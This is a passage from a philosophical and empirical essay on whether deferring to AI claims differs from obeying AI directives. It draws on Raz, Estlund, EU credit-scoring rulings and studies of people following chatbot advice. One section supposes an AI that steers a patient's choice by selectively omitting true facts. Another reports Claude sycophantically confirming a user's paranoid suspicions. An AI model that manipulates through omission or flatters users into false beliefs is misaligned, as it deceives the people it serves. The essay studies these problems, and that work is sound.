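3. So if Nora is rational and keeps this belief, she will intend to take the drug, without having judged the merits herself.
4. If she had obeyed the directive "take the drug", she would have had the same intention, also without judging the merits.
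5. So believing the claim does the work of obeying the directive.

The philosopher John Broome calls the requirement in step 2 "enkrasia". Someone who sincerely believes that she ought to see a dentist this week, but doesn't intend to, is being weak-willed. Believing the 20% figure brings no such requirement, so Tom and Nora can both believe it and rationally intend different things.

Wolff's definition of obedience doesn't cover this case, because he doesn't count someone as obeying if a command leads her to believe that she ought to act. But he had in mind someone who comes to see the point of the act, and Nora has only read a sentence on a screen. Wolff thinks responsibility requires reflection, and she has done no more of it than if she had obeyed.

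The argument is also a problem for Hurd and others who, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat political authorities as experts on people's duties. Treating commands as testimony does little to restore citizens' own judgement if they believe whatever the government tells them about their duties and then act on it.

One reply is that a belief stays open to revision. Step 2 requires Nora not to believe that she ought to take the drug while lacking the intention to take it, and she can satisfy this requirement by giving up the belief. If she remembers a stomach ulcer that she never mentioned to anyone, she may stop believing that she ought to take the drug, and then she is not required to intend to take it. By contrast, an order given to a soldier stays in force even if the soldier stops thinking it wise.

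This is a real difference, but it helps Nora only if something prompts her to reconsider. If she has let the system's answer replace her own reasons, as the preemption view recommends, she has set aside many of the thoughts that might have prompted her to.

She still has one kind of evidence, because whether she ought to take the drug depends partly on *B* and *C*, which describe her. Suppose Tom reads the same sentence and finds that he doesn't want the drug. His reluctance is some evidence that the system has assumed the wrong weights for him. But it could also come from a fear of hospitals that he would rather not act on, so he needs to ask himself which it is.

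The system may be far better than Tom at estimating the risk of a clot and worse at identifying what he cares about. On Zagzebski's truth thesis, he should believe its answers only on questions where he judges that doing so is more likely to get him to the truth than working them out himself. That could easily include "20%" and exclude "you ought to take the drug". The exception is a system that can identify his aims better than he can. People often mispredict what they will regret, and a model given years of Tom's messages might predict it more accurately. If so, the revision reply is much weaker, and the collapse argument is at its strongest.

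### Knowing better and having the right to rule

The political philosopher David Estlund gives another reply in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He argues that knowing best what should be done doesn't give someone the right to rule, and he calls the inference that it does the "expert/boss fallacy".

Suppose Tom's chance of a clot is 60%. The system displays "you ought to take the drug", which is correct even given how he weighs the benefits and harms, and he refuses. He has made a bad mistake, but he hasn't disobeyed anyone, and the hospital may not hold him down and inject him. A driver who breaks a legitimate speed limit, by contrast, violates a duty that the government had the power to give him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a normative power, an ability to change what people owe or may do, with promising and consenting as everyday examples. Expertise about clots doesn't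 give the system this power.

People can also hold power without the relevant knowledge. In a discussion of Zagzebski's book, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady pointed out that the people who hold power in a church may not be its wisest or holiest members. Zagzebski agreed that this matters, and added that when those in power lead a community in reflecting on how it should be governed, they are strongly biased towards keeping their position.

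Estlund's distinction is awkward for Raz, whose normal justification thesis seems to move from "you would do better by following this source" to "this source has authority over you". Raz can reply that his independence condition would protect Tom's choices about his own body. The condition protects the ward doctor's choices less, because she decides for other people, who would mostly prefer her to get the answer right.

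Estlund doesn't think authority always needs actual consent. He imagines a flight attendant who takes charge after a plane crash and tells an unhurt passenger to help with the injured, but the passenger refuses to accept her direction. Estlund argues that the passenger is wrong to refuse, and that he is therefore under her authority just as if he had agreed. An AI system that coordinated ambulances after an earthquake might conceivably acquire some authority over drivers in this way. Its authority would depend at least as much on the injured people's need for coordinated help as on its expertise. But Tom wrongs nobody by refusing to let a diagnostic system direct him to take a drug meant only for him, so the argument gives the system no authority over him.

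The distinction shows that accuracy alone, however great, wouldn't entitle an AI to give orders. It doesn't refute the collapse argument, which doesn't depend on Nora having a duty to the system. She avoids the problem with obedience if the problem is that somebody else has the right to direct her, but not if it is that she acted without making up her own mind.

### Deferring about right and wrong

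Tom and Nora are deciding about themselves, but many claims about what a person ought to do concern what she owes to others. Pessimists about moral testimony worry most about these claims.

Suppose two patients need the last intensive care bed, and the system displays "you ought to give it to the younger one". The doctor believes this only because the system displayed it. Hills would object, as she does in the case of Eleanor the vegetarian, that the doctor doesn't understand why it is right. The doctor can't explain the decision to the older patient's family, and won't know what to do next week if the younger of two patients is less likely to recover. Howell adds that such a belief may never fit with the person's other beliefs, so that it leads to nothing further. *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority* also quotes Roger Crisp, who thinks that deferring on even a single moral issue damages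 autonomy, unless we set the standards for governing oneself "quite low".

David Enoch replied to the pessimists in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). He imagines a man who tends to support his country's wars when they begin and to conclude later that they were unjustified. The man's friend recognizes from the start that they are unjustified. When the next war approaches, Enoch thinks the man should defer to his friend, because otherwise he knowingly takes a greater risk of supporting something terrible. Enoch can agree that it would be better if the man didn't need his friend, but other people would be the ones harmed if he insisted on working it out himself and got it wrong.

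The same reasoning applies to the hospital case. If the doctor would decide 80 of 100 such cases rightly and the system would decide 90 rightly, she would wrong ten more patients or families by relying on her own judgment. It would be hard to justify this to them by saying that she was exercising her moral understanding.

Those two figures may be hard to obtain. Sarah McGrath argues that moral experts are difficult to identify because we have no independent check on their answers. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but the doctor can't use a scan to check who should have had the bed.

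Enoch's man can partly avoid this problem because he keeps coming to agree with his friend's earlier judgements. This resembles Zagzebski's reflection thesis, in which the test is whether a belief will survive careful reflection. A hospital could similarly seal an AI's verdicts on difficult cases for a year, then see how often they match what the staff have come to think. The sealing matters because if the staff read the AI's arguments in the meantime, their agreement might show only that the AI argues persuasively.

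Zagzebski holds that authority justifies moral beliefs in the same way as any others. She calls refusing to accept this a form of egoism and thinks it is incoherent. She also thinks testimony can't convey understanding, so she can agree with Hills about what the deferring doctor lacks and with Enoch about what the doctor should believe.

Her position fits everyday cases well. In an example from *Anscombe, Anarchism, and Authority*, a student called Elias may fail his literature class and considers having an AI write his next essay. His mother tells him it would be wrong to use AI for even part of it. If he believes her without seeing why, he still avoids cheating, and he can ask her to explain later. Anscombe would add that the choice is still his.

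Moral deference to an AI therefore seems worse than factual deference mainly because the evidence for it is weaker. The doctor has trial results for the 20%, but she probably has nothing comparable for the claim about the bed. She also owes the older patient's family an explanation, whereas she doesn't usually owe anyone an explanation for believing an accurate estimate. A system that gave its reasons could help her explain, provided she came to understand why they were good reasons and didn't merely repeat them.

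### Choosing which facts to report

An AI could steer Tom's choice with true statements alone if its designers or its training led it to favour one outcome. Nothing so far has suggested this threat from purely factual output.

Suppose that Tom's chance of a clot is 20% before anyone examines him, which is odds of 1 to 4. A swollen calf doubles the odds and a normal oxygen level halves them, so with both findings the chance is still 20%. If the system reports both, Tom declines the drug. If it reports only the calf, he puts the chance at 33% (odds of 2 to 4), which is above his threshold of 25%, so he accepts. Nora would accept whichever finding the system left out. Even if she heard only about her normal oxygen level, she would put the chance at 11%, which is above her threshold of 10%. Leaving out a fact is most likely to change the decisions of people who are close to their threshold, and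 a system that has learned a patient's aims could identify those people.

Tom has apparently done everything Wolff asks. He listened to the information, weighed it by his own aims and made the final decision himself. Even so, whoever controlled the choice of facts controlled what he did, and this control was harder to notice and refuse than an order would have been.

A patient's record may run to thousands of entries, so the system has to select which ones to report, and an omission alone shows very little. A better test is whether the system would have reported the oxygen level if it had been low. If it reports low oxygen but omits normal oxygen, its reports lean towards treatment. An auditor could check for this by comparing the system's reports with the records of many patients. Tom can't do that from a single conversation, but he can ask what evidence points the other way.

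A very wary patient could protect himself by considering what the system leaves out. If Tom knew that the hospital always measures oxygen, and that the system reports it only when it is low, he could infer from the missing report that his was normal, and so get back to 20%. But few patients know enough about how the system reports results to do this.

### Scores that institutions act on

A factual output can also settle what happens to people who never see it. A bank that earns 10 on every loan a customer repays and loses 90 on every default should lend whenever the chance of default is below 10%. This cutoff works like the treatment threshold, but it depends on the bank's aims instead of the patient's. Once the bank has put the cutoff into software, each applicant's risk score settles whether they get a loan, and their own aims play no part.

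In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether such a score is itself a decision. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans by comparing them with groups of people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the company what data it held on her. It told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but cited trade secrecy and refused to say which factors it used or how it weighted them. It added that it only sent information to its partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

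This defence relies on the difference between a claim and a directive. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA in effect argued that it had made a claim and the bank had made the decision.

The CJEU rejected it, holding that the word "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender draws strongly on a score in this way, producing the score already counts as an automated decision. The GDPR prohibits such a decision unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

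The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, because it would not have made a decision. The bank could not explain the score either, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) noted, the score counts as a decision on this reasoning because of a finding of fact about how banks behave. The same score would not have been a decision if it had gone to a lender who gave it little weight. That fits the point that wording alone doesn't make an output a claim or a directive.

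But the finding doesn't show whether anyone at the bank was deferring to the score. A loan officer who studied every application might also refuse nearly everyone with a low score, because the score was accurate and the bank's cutoff sensible. Another might refuse the same people without reading their files. OQ would get the same letter from both. The court's test concerns the effect on her and has little to do with the loan officer's autonomy.

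Later courts have disagreed about how much it matters that a third party acts on the score. OLG Bamberg's *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), an order from a Bavarian appeal court, holds that the automated decision must take effect without anyone else stepping in on their own responsibility, so producing or passing on a score is not enough. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), keeps closer to the original test and asks whether the score decisively guides what the third party does.

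Applicants have had great difficulty proving this because they can't see how the bank decides. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) presumed that a company which pays for scores is decisively influenced by them, unless there is evidence to the contrary. On 21 October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice adopted its own presumption. Hubrig (2026) writes in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* that if SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows closely, courts will presume that the score caused the refusal. According to Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, the judges named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

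In some cases, no person decides whether to act on the claim. datenschutz-notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* describes an Austrian who applied online for an energy contract. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it about a minute later based on a score from the credit agency KSV1870. Austria's data protection authority found that no human had been involved. In 2025 it prohibited KSV1870 from calculating scores on this person for automated decisions without consent. It accepted the supplier's own automated screening as necessary for entering into a contract, but reprimanded the supplier for explaining too little. The authority was stricter with KSV1870, which produced the score, than with the supplier, which acted on it, largely because KSV1870 had no contract with the applicant to rely on.

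*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR (2025)* reports that, after an automated check, a phone company refused an Austrian woman with a good credit score a contract worth only €10 a month. As *Explaining Credit Scores* recounts, the EU court used her case in February 2025 to confirm its SCHUFA ruling, even though the phone company could be seen as having made the final decision.

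These rulings give people a way to challenge a score that has already harmed them, but they do less for someone who wants to plan ahead. Although the German judges rejected SCHUFA's blanket appeal to trade secrecy, they also set aside earlier judgments that had favoured consumers, and n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that a court in Dresden must hear four of the cases again. Hubrig objects that people can now demand a detailed account of how SCHUFA weighs its criteria only after a score has done them concrete harm. Under the October rulings, a tenant deciding which bill to pay first may not be able to find out how the score weighs a late phone bill until a landlord has turned her down. SCHUFA has been moving since the spring to a new score with twelve published criteria, though Hubrig doubts that it is as transparent as the company suggests.

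## Experiments on people given AI claims, advice or instructions

Experiments can reveal more about deference than documents such as a bank's refusal letters, which don't show whether its loan officers deferred to the credit score. Experimenters control what people see, so they can show one group a claim and another a recommendation based on the same information, and they can make some outputs wrong on purpose.

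### Describing a situation or recommending an act

In an early comparison of this kind, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Ice can reduce an aircraft's lift, and the right response depends on where the ice has formed. Nine pilots had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed the aircraft's condition, and nine had a command display that gave instructions.

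Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than those with no aid, especially with command displays and with unfamiliar icing. A pilot who reads a false report of ice on the tail still has to choose a response, which gives him a moment to notice that the aircraft isn't handling as he would expect. If he follows a command, he can skip that moment. This explanation is plausible, but nine pilots per group is a very small sample, and false reports did harm too.

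*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes a much larger experiment, with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, that used an old language model. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in mental health emergencies, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it indicated that he was Muslim.

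One group of participants had no AI help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-2, a language model released in 2019. The researchers had trained one version to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat these men the same as others. Some of the participants with AI help saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". The rest saw "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag where the model would have recommended medical help.

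Without AI, neither clinicians nor non-experts showed a detectable bias. When clinicians received recommendations from the biased model, their odds of calling the police were about 1.5 times as high for an African-American man as for a white man, and the gap for Muslim men was about the same size. Non-experts were affected at least as much. Flags from the same model produced no detectable gap in either group.

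Adam and colleagues also measured how far a suggestion to call the police multiplied a participant's odds of doing so:

| | Recommendation, unbiased model | Recommendation, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

A figure of 1 means no effect. A figure of 2.82 means that someone who would otherwise have a 30% chance of calling the police has a chance of about 55%. Of the figures for the flags, only 1.57 differs reliably from 1.

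This is good evidence that wording changes what people do, but it doesn't show that the recommendations made them stop using their own judgment. A "risk of violence" could mean a 5% chance or a 60% chance, and the participant has to decide whether it is high enough to justify calling the police. "You should call" already includes that decision, much as "start the drug" assumes a treatment threshold. Someone who considered both outputs carefully might therefore give the flag less weight because it gave less information. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to tell every participant that the flag and the recommendation appeared for exactly the same calls.

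One drawback of the flags was that non-experts showed no clear response to them, even when they came from the unbiased model. The milder wording therefore protected these participants partly by leaving the system with hardly any influence. The results also may not fully carry over to real emergencies, since participants made their choices in an online survey and the summaries explicitly stated each man's race.

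More recently, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues studied what happens after the advice stops. In *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do*, they had about 300 chess players, 36 of them titled masters, play full games. In some games, a chess program either showed them the best move at certain critical moments or only alerted them that the moment was critical. In other games, they had no help.

Players who saw the best move did better at that moment but made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. The alerts improved the immediate move less, though expert players got over 70% of the benefit from them, and play afterwards was stronger. Both kinds of help were better than none. Unlike the ward doctor's 20%, an alert gives the player no answer to believe. "Your queen will be trapped in three moves" would be a closer match to the 20%, and a player who simply believed that might also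 lose track of the game.

### Believing right and wrong answers

Experiments with newer language models have more often varied whether the AI is right. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

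In their first experiment, 121 people solved seven such puzzles alone, and 238 could consult the chatbot GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. People opened the chat for slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 93% of the time and wrong ones 80% of the time.

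People working alone got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot available got 71% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves.

The 80% figure exaggerates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. If we assume that those who opened the chat would otherwise have done as well as the group working alone, we can calculate from the overall scores that a wrong answer from the chatbot lowered their accuracy from about 46% to about 19%. So it turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly 27 of every 100 consultations where it was wrong. In most of the other cases where people followed it, they would probably have been wrong without it.

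Access to the chatbot also did slightly more good than harm overall. About half its answers were wrong, yet people who could use it averaged about 51%, compared with 46% for those working alone. If the chatbot had been right on a fraction *p* of the puzzles, people with access would have scored about 71*p* + 31.5(1 − *p*) percent, which is better than working alone whenever *p* is above about 36%. A person who "surrenders" to a chatbot that is usually right may therefore be acting sensibly, as Shaw and Nave acknowledge.

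But people were poor at telling good answers from bad ones. Those with access to the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it. Their confidence didn't reliably fall as the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. The ratings also suggest that many participants believed the answers rather than just accepting them to finish the survey.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after every puzzle whether they had got it right. These participants rejected 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed slightly more of the correct ones. To reject mainly the wrong answers, they had to think about the puzzles themselves, so they could evidently still use their own judgement, and did so more when they had a reason to. That fits Dougherty's suggestion that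 much apparent preemption is a decision about how to use one's time. Since these participants got both the money and the feedback, it isn't clear from this experiment which mattered.

Time pressure lowered people's scores, but the chatbot's accuracy affected its users' scores about as much as before. With 30 seconds per puzzle, people got 33% right without the chatbot, compared with 47% when they had unlimited time. Those who had used it at least twice got 71% right when it was correct and 12% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% without a time limit. These people chose to use the chatbot, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

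*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations from an AI made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations gave no significant improvement over having none. Among students who saw misleading explanations, confidence was not a reliable guide to which answers were right. A plausible false explanation is hard for novices like these to reject, even though explanations ought to help people judge a claim on its merits.

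Designers have tried to make people more selective about when they rely on AI advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from pictures. They answered alone, then saw a language model's advice in one of three forms meant to improve their reliance on it, and answered again. The changes reduced over-reliance but generally did not get people to rely on the advice when they should. As with the flags in the crisis hotline experiment, it seems easier to reduce people's use of an AI than to improve how they use it.

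### Acting on personal advice

Much of what people ask chatbots concerns their own lives and, unlike a puzzle, may have no correct answer. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

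This may overstate how much people deferred to the AI, since 60% of those who had only chatted about hobbies also said they had followed its advice. Luettgau and colleagues relied on self-reports and warn that participants may have misremembered what they did or wanted to give a good impression. Some of the advice may also have matched what people already had in mind, although they were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had found surprising.

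The researchers also instructed the chatbot to give some people actionable advice and others general advice, which made no detectable difference to how many followed it. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user raised the share who followed the advice from about 74% to 78%. Neither comparison tests whether people obey a chatbot's orders, because this chatbot left every decision to the user.

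People followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice, and 62% said they had followed it even for the problems they rated most severe. On Raz's account, this would be reasonable if they did better by following the chatbot than by deciding for themselves, but the trial provides little evidence that they did. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported lower well-being than those who had talked about hobbies, and a few weeks later the two groups did not differ. However, well-being is only one measure of good advice. A chatbot may be right to advise someone to see a dentist even if that person feels no happier three weeks after following the advice.

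When researchers measured behaviour directly, they found less influence. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) asked people to make a donation decision with real incentives after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots offered more facts and gave their opinions more often. Even so, donation decisions did not differ between the three groups.

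The two results may be compatible. Luettgau's participants wanted help with a problem they had raised themselves, whereas a donation depends heavily on what a person cares about, which a convincing adviser may not change. People also seem to examine the reasons given for moral advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which participants seldom adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification. If they had deferred without judging the merits of the advice, the quality of the justification should have mattered much less.

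### Beliefs and actions in real conversations

Experiments last minutes or weeks, and participants know they are being studied. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude during one week of December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models rate the transcripts and summarise the patterns.

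Researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, lead her to make value judgements that aren't really hers, or lead her to act against her own values. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer but occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

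Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, not just that it could. They found signs of distorted beliefs in about 1 conversation in 2,100 and of distorted actions in about 1 in 5,600, but none of distorted value judgements.

These figures don't show that people give up their judgement about facts more readily than their judgement about what to do, because the signs were different in each case. A distorted belief could show up when a user acted on something false, while a distorted action typically showed up when a user came back and expressed regret. A user who had gradually taken on Claude's values might never say anything to reveal it. Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI often won't return to tell it so. But rating errors could also make the figures too high. If the rating model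 wrongly marked 1 in 5,000 harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about a quarter of the severe cases of potential belief distortion.

The figures also don't measure deference. If someone accepts an accurate diagnosis from Claude without checking it, she has deferred, but her beliefs are not distorted. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring does not necessarily disempower people.

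Many of the distorted beliefs began with the user. The most common cause was flattering agreement, as when someone suspected that relatives and government agencies were following her and Claude replied "CONFIRMED". Users often asked for such confirmation and built further suspicions on it. Unlike the ward doctor who replaces her 5% with the system's 20%, such a user keeps her own view and treats the AI's agreement as independent support, although the AI may agree only because of what she typed.

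The conversations about action contain clearer cases of deference. Some users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send its messages word for word. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In rarer cases, users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions, which treats it as a practical authority whether or not it could be one. Conversations in which users treated Claude as an authority also showed signs of actual distortion more often, though people already struggling may have been more inclined to treat it that way.

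Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They may not have noticed a problem, or they may have wanted someone else to decide, but researchers can't tell which from transcripts alone.

### Separating evidence from surrender

In all these studies, compliance doesn't show why someone followed the AI. Suppose the ward doctor follows the clot system for 90 patients out of 100. She may have weighed its output each time and found it decisive, let it replace her own judgement, or reached the same conclusion herself. Shaw and Nave count it as surrender whenever someone consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer. That includes a person who thinks hard about the bat and ball, gets 10 cents and then sees the same answer from the chatbot.

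Recording people's views both before and after they see the output gives more information. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed photographs of faces to 377 Americans, who estimated how likely it was that each person was over 21. An AI then displayed either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and the participants could revise their estimates. The researchers paid them for accuracy and collected about 60,000 pairs of estimates.

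Participants' final estimates depended heavily on their first ones, so they had not let the AI's answer replace their own. When two first estimates differed by 10 points and the AI gave the same answer in both cases, the final estimates still differed by about 7 points on average. The AI moved estimates towards its answer by only about 7 points on average.

Participants didn't weigh the evidence as the total evidence view recommends, either. Those who already thought a person was probably over 21 hardly changed their estimates when the AI agreed. Yet agreement from an independent source with a good record should raise their confidence. If a participant starts at 70% and the AI is right four times in five, she should end at about 90%. Participants changed their estimates most when they had been nearly certain and the AI contradicted them. They seem to have used it mainly to check for mistakes.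 The pattern was the same whether or not the researchers told them how accurate the AI was.

Experts may change their minds even less. Kovach and colleagues describe a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's assessment of X-rays relative to their own. So people can rely too much on an AI when solving puzzles and too little in their own profession.

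However, people may defer completely to the AI in some cases even if they do not on average. If a participant adopted the AI's answer for three faces in ten and ignored it for the rest, her final estimates would depend on her first ones about as much as Kovach and colleagues found. Asking for a first estimate also makes people form a judgement they might not have formed otherwise. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) likewise has participants choose a pension portfolio before they see one recommended by an AI. Someone who asks a chatbot before thinking about her pension may treat its answer quite differently.

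A better test would give participants evidence that the AI lacks. Imagine medical students judging patients, half of whom have a clot. A system that is right 80% of the time reads each scan. Each student also sees a blood test that the system has not seen, and the experimenters vary how reliable this test is. Everyone knows these figures, and the blood test's errors are independent of the system's. When the system reports a clot, the student's estimate of the chance of one should be as follows:

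| Blood test is right | If she weighs both and they agree | If she weighs both and they conflict | If she lets the system replace her reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 86% | 73% | 80% |
| 70% of the time | 90% | 63% | 80% |
| 90% of the time | 97% | 31% | 80% |

A student who answers 80% whatever her blood test shows has set her own evidence aside. If her answers spread out as in the middle columns, she is treating the system's output as evidence. The experimenters could tell another group that the system had already taken the blood test into account. Those students would have good reason to stay near 80%, because adjusting for the test would count it twice. So a student who responds to the blood test only when the system hasn't seen it is still using her judgement, even if she often agrees with it.

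This would not rule out every version of preemption. Grundmann lets people keep evidence that the authority lacks, so someone following his version would use the private blood test too. To test his view, the students would also have to judge the same scans as the system, as Kovach's participants judged the same faces. If their errors were independent of the system's, their own readings should count on the total evidence view but not on Grundmann's.

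The same experiment could compare claims with directives. One group would read "there is probably a clot", another "I would treat" and another "start the drug". All three groups would know that the messages appear for exactly the same patients, which removes the ambiguity in the crisis hotline experiment. A student whose 90% reliable test conflicts with the system should put the chance of a clot at 31%. If treating someone without a clot is as bad as failing to treat someone who has one, she should withhold the drug. If she reports 31% but gives the drug because of the instruction, she has acted against her own estimate.

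She might still do this to avoid blame or to please the experimenters. They could show other students the same words from a fellow student who is also right 80% of the time but has no authority to direct anyone. Wolff's passenger on the sinking ship would follow the orders whoever was shouting them. If the students followed "start the drug" equally often from both sources, they would probably be using it as evidence. If they followed it more often from the system after hearing that the hospital had put it in charge, the system's accuracy could not explain the difference, because the fellow student was just as accurate.
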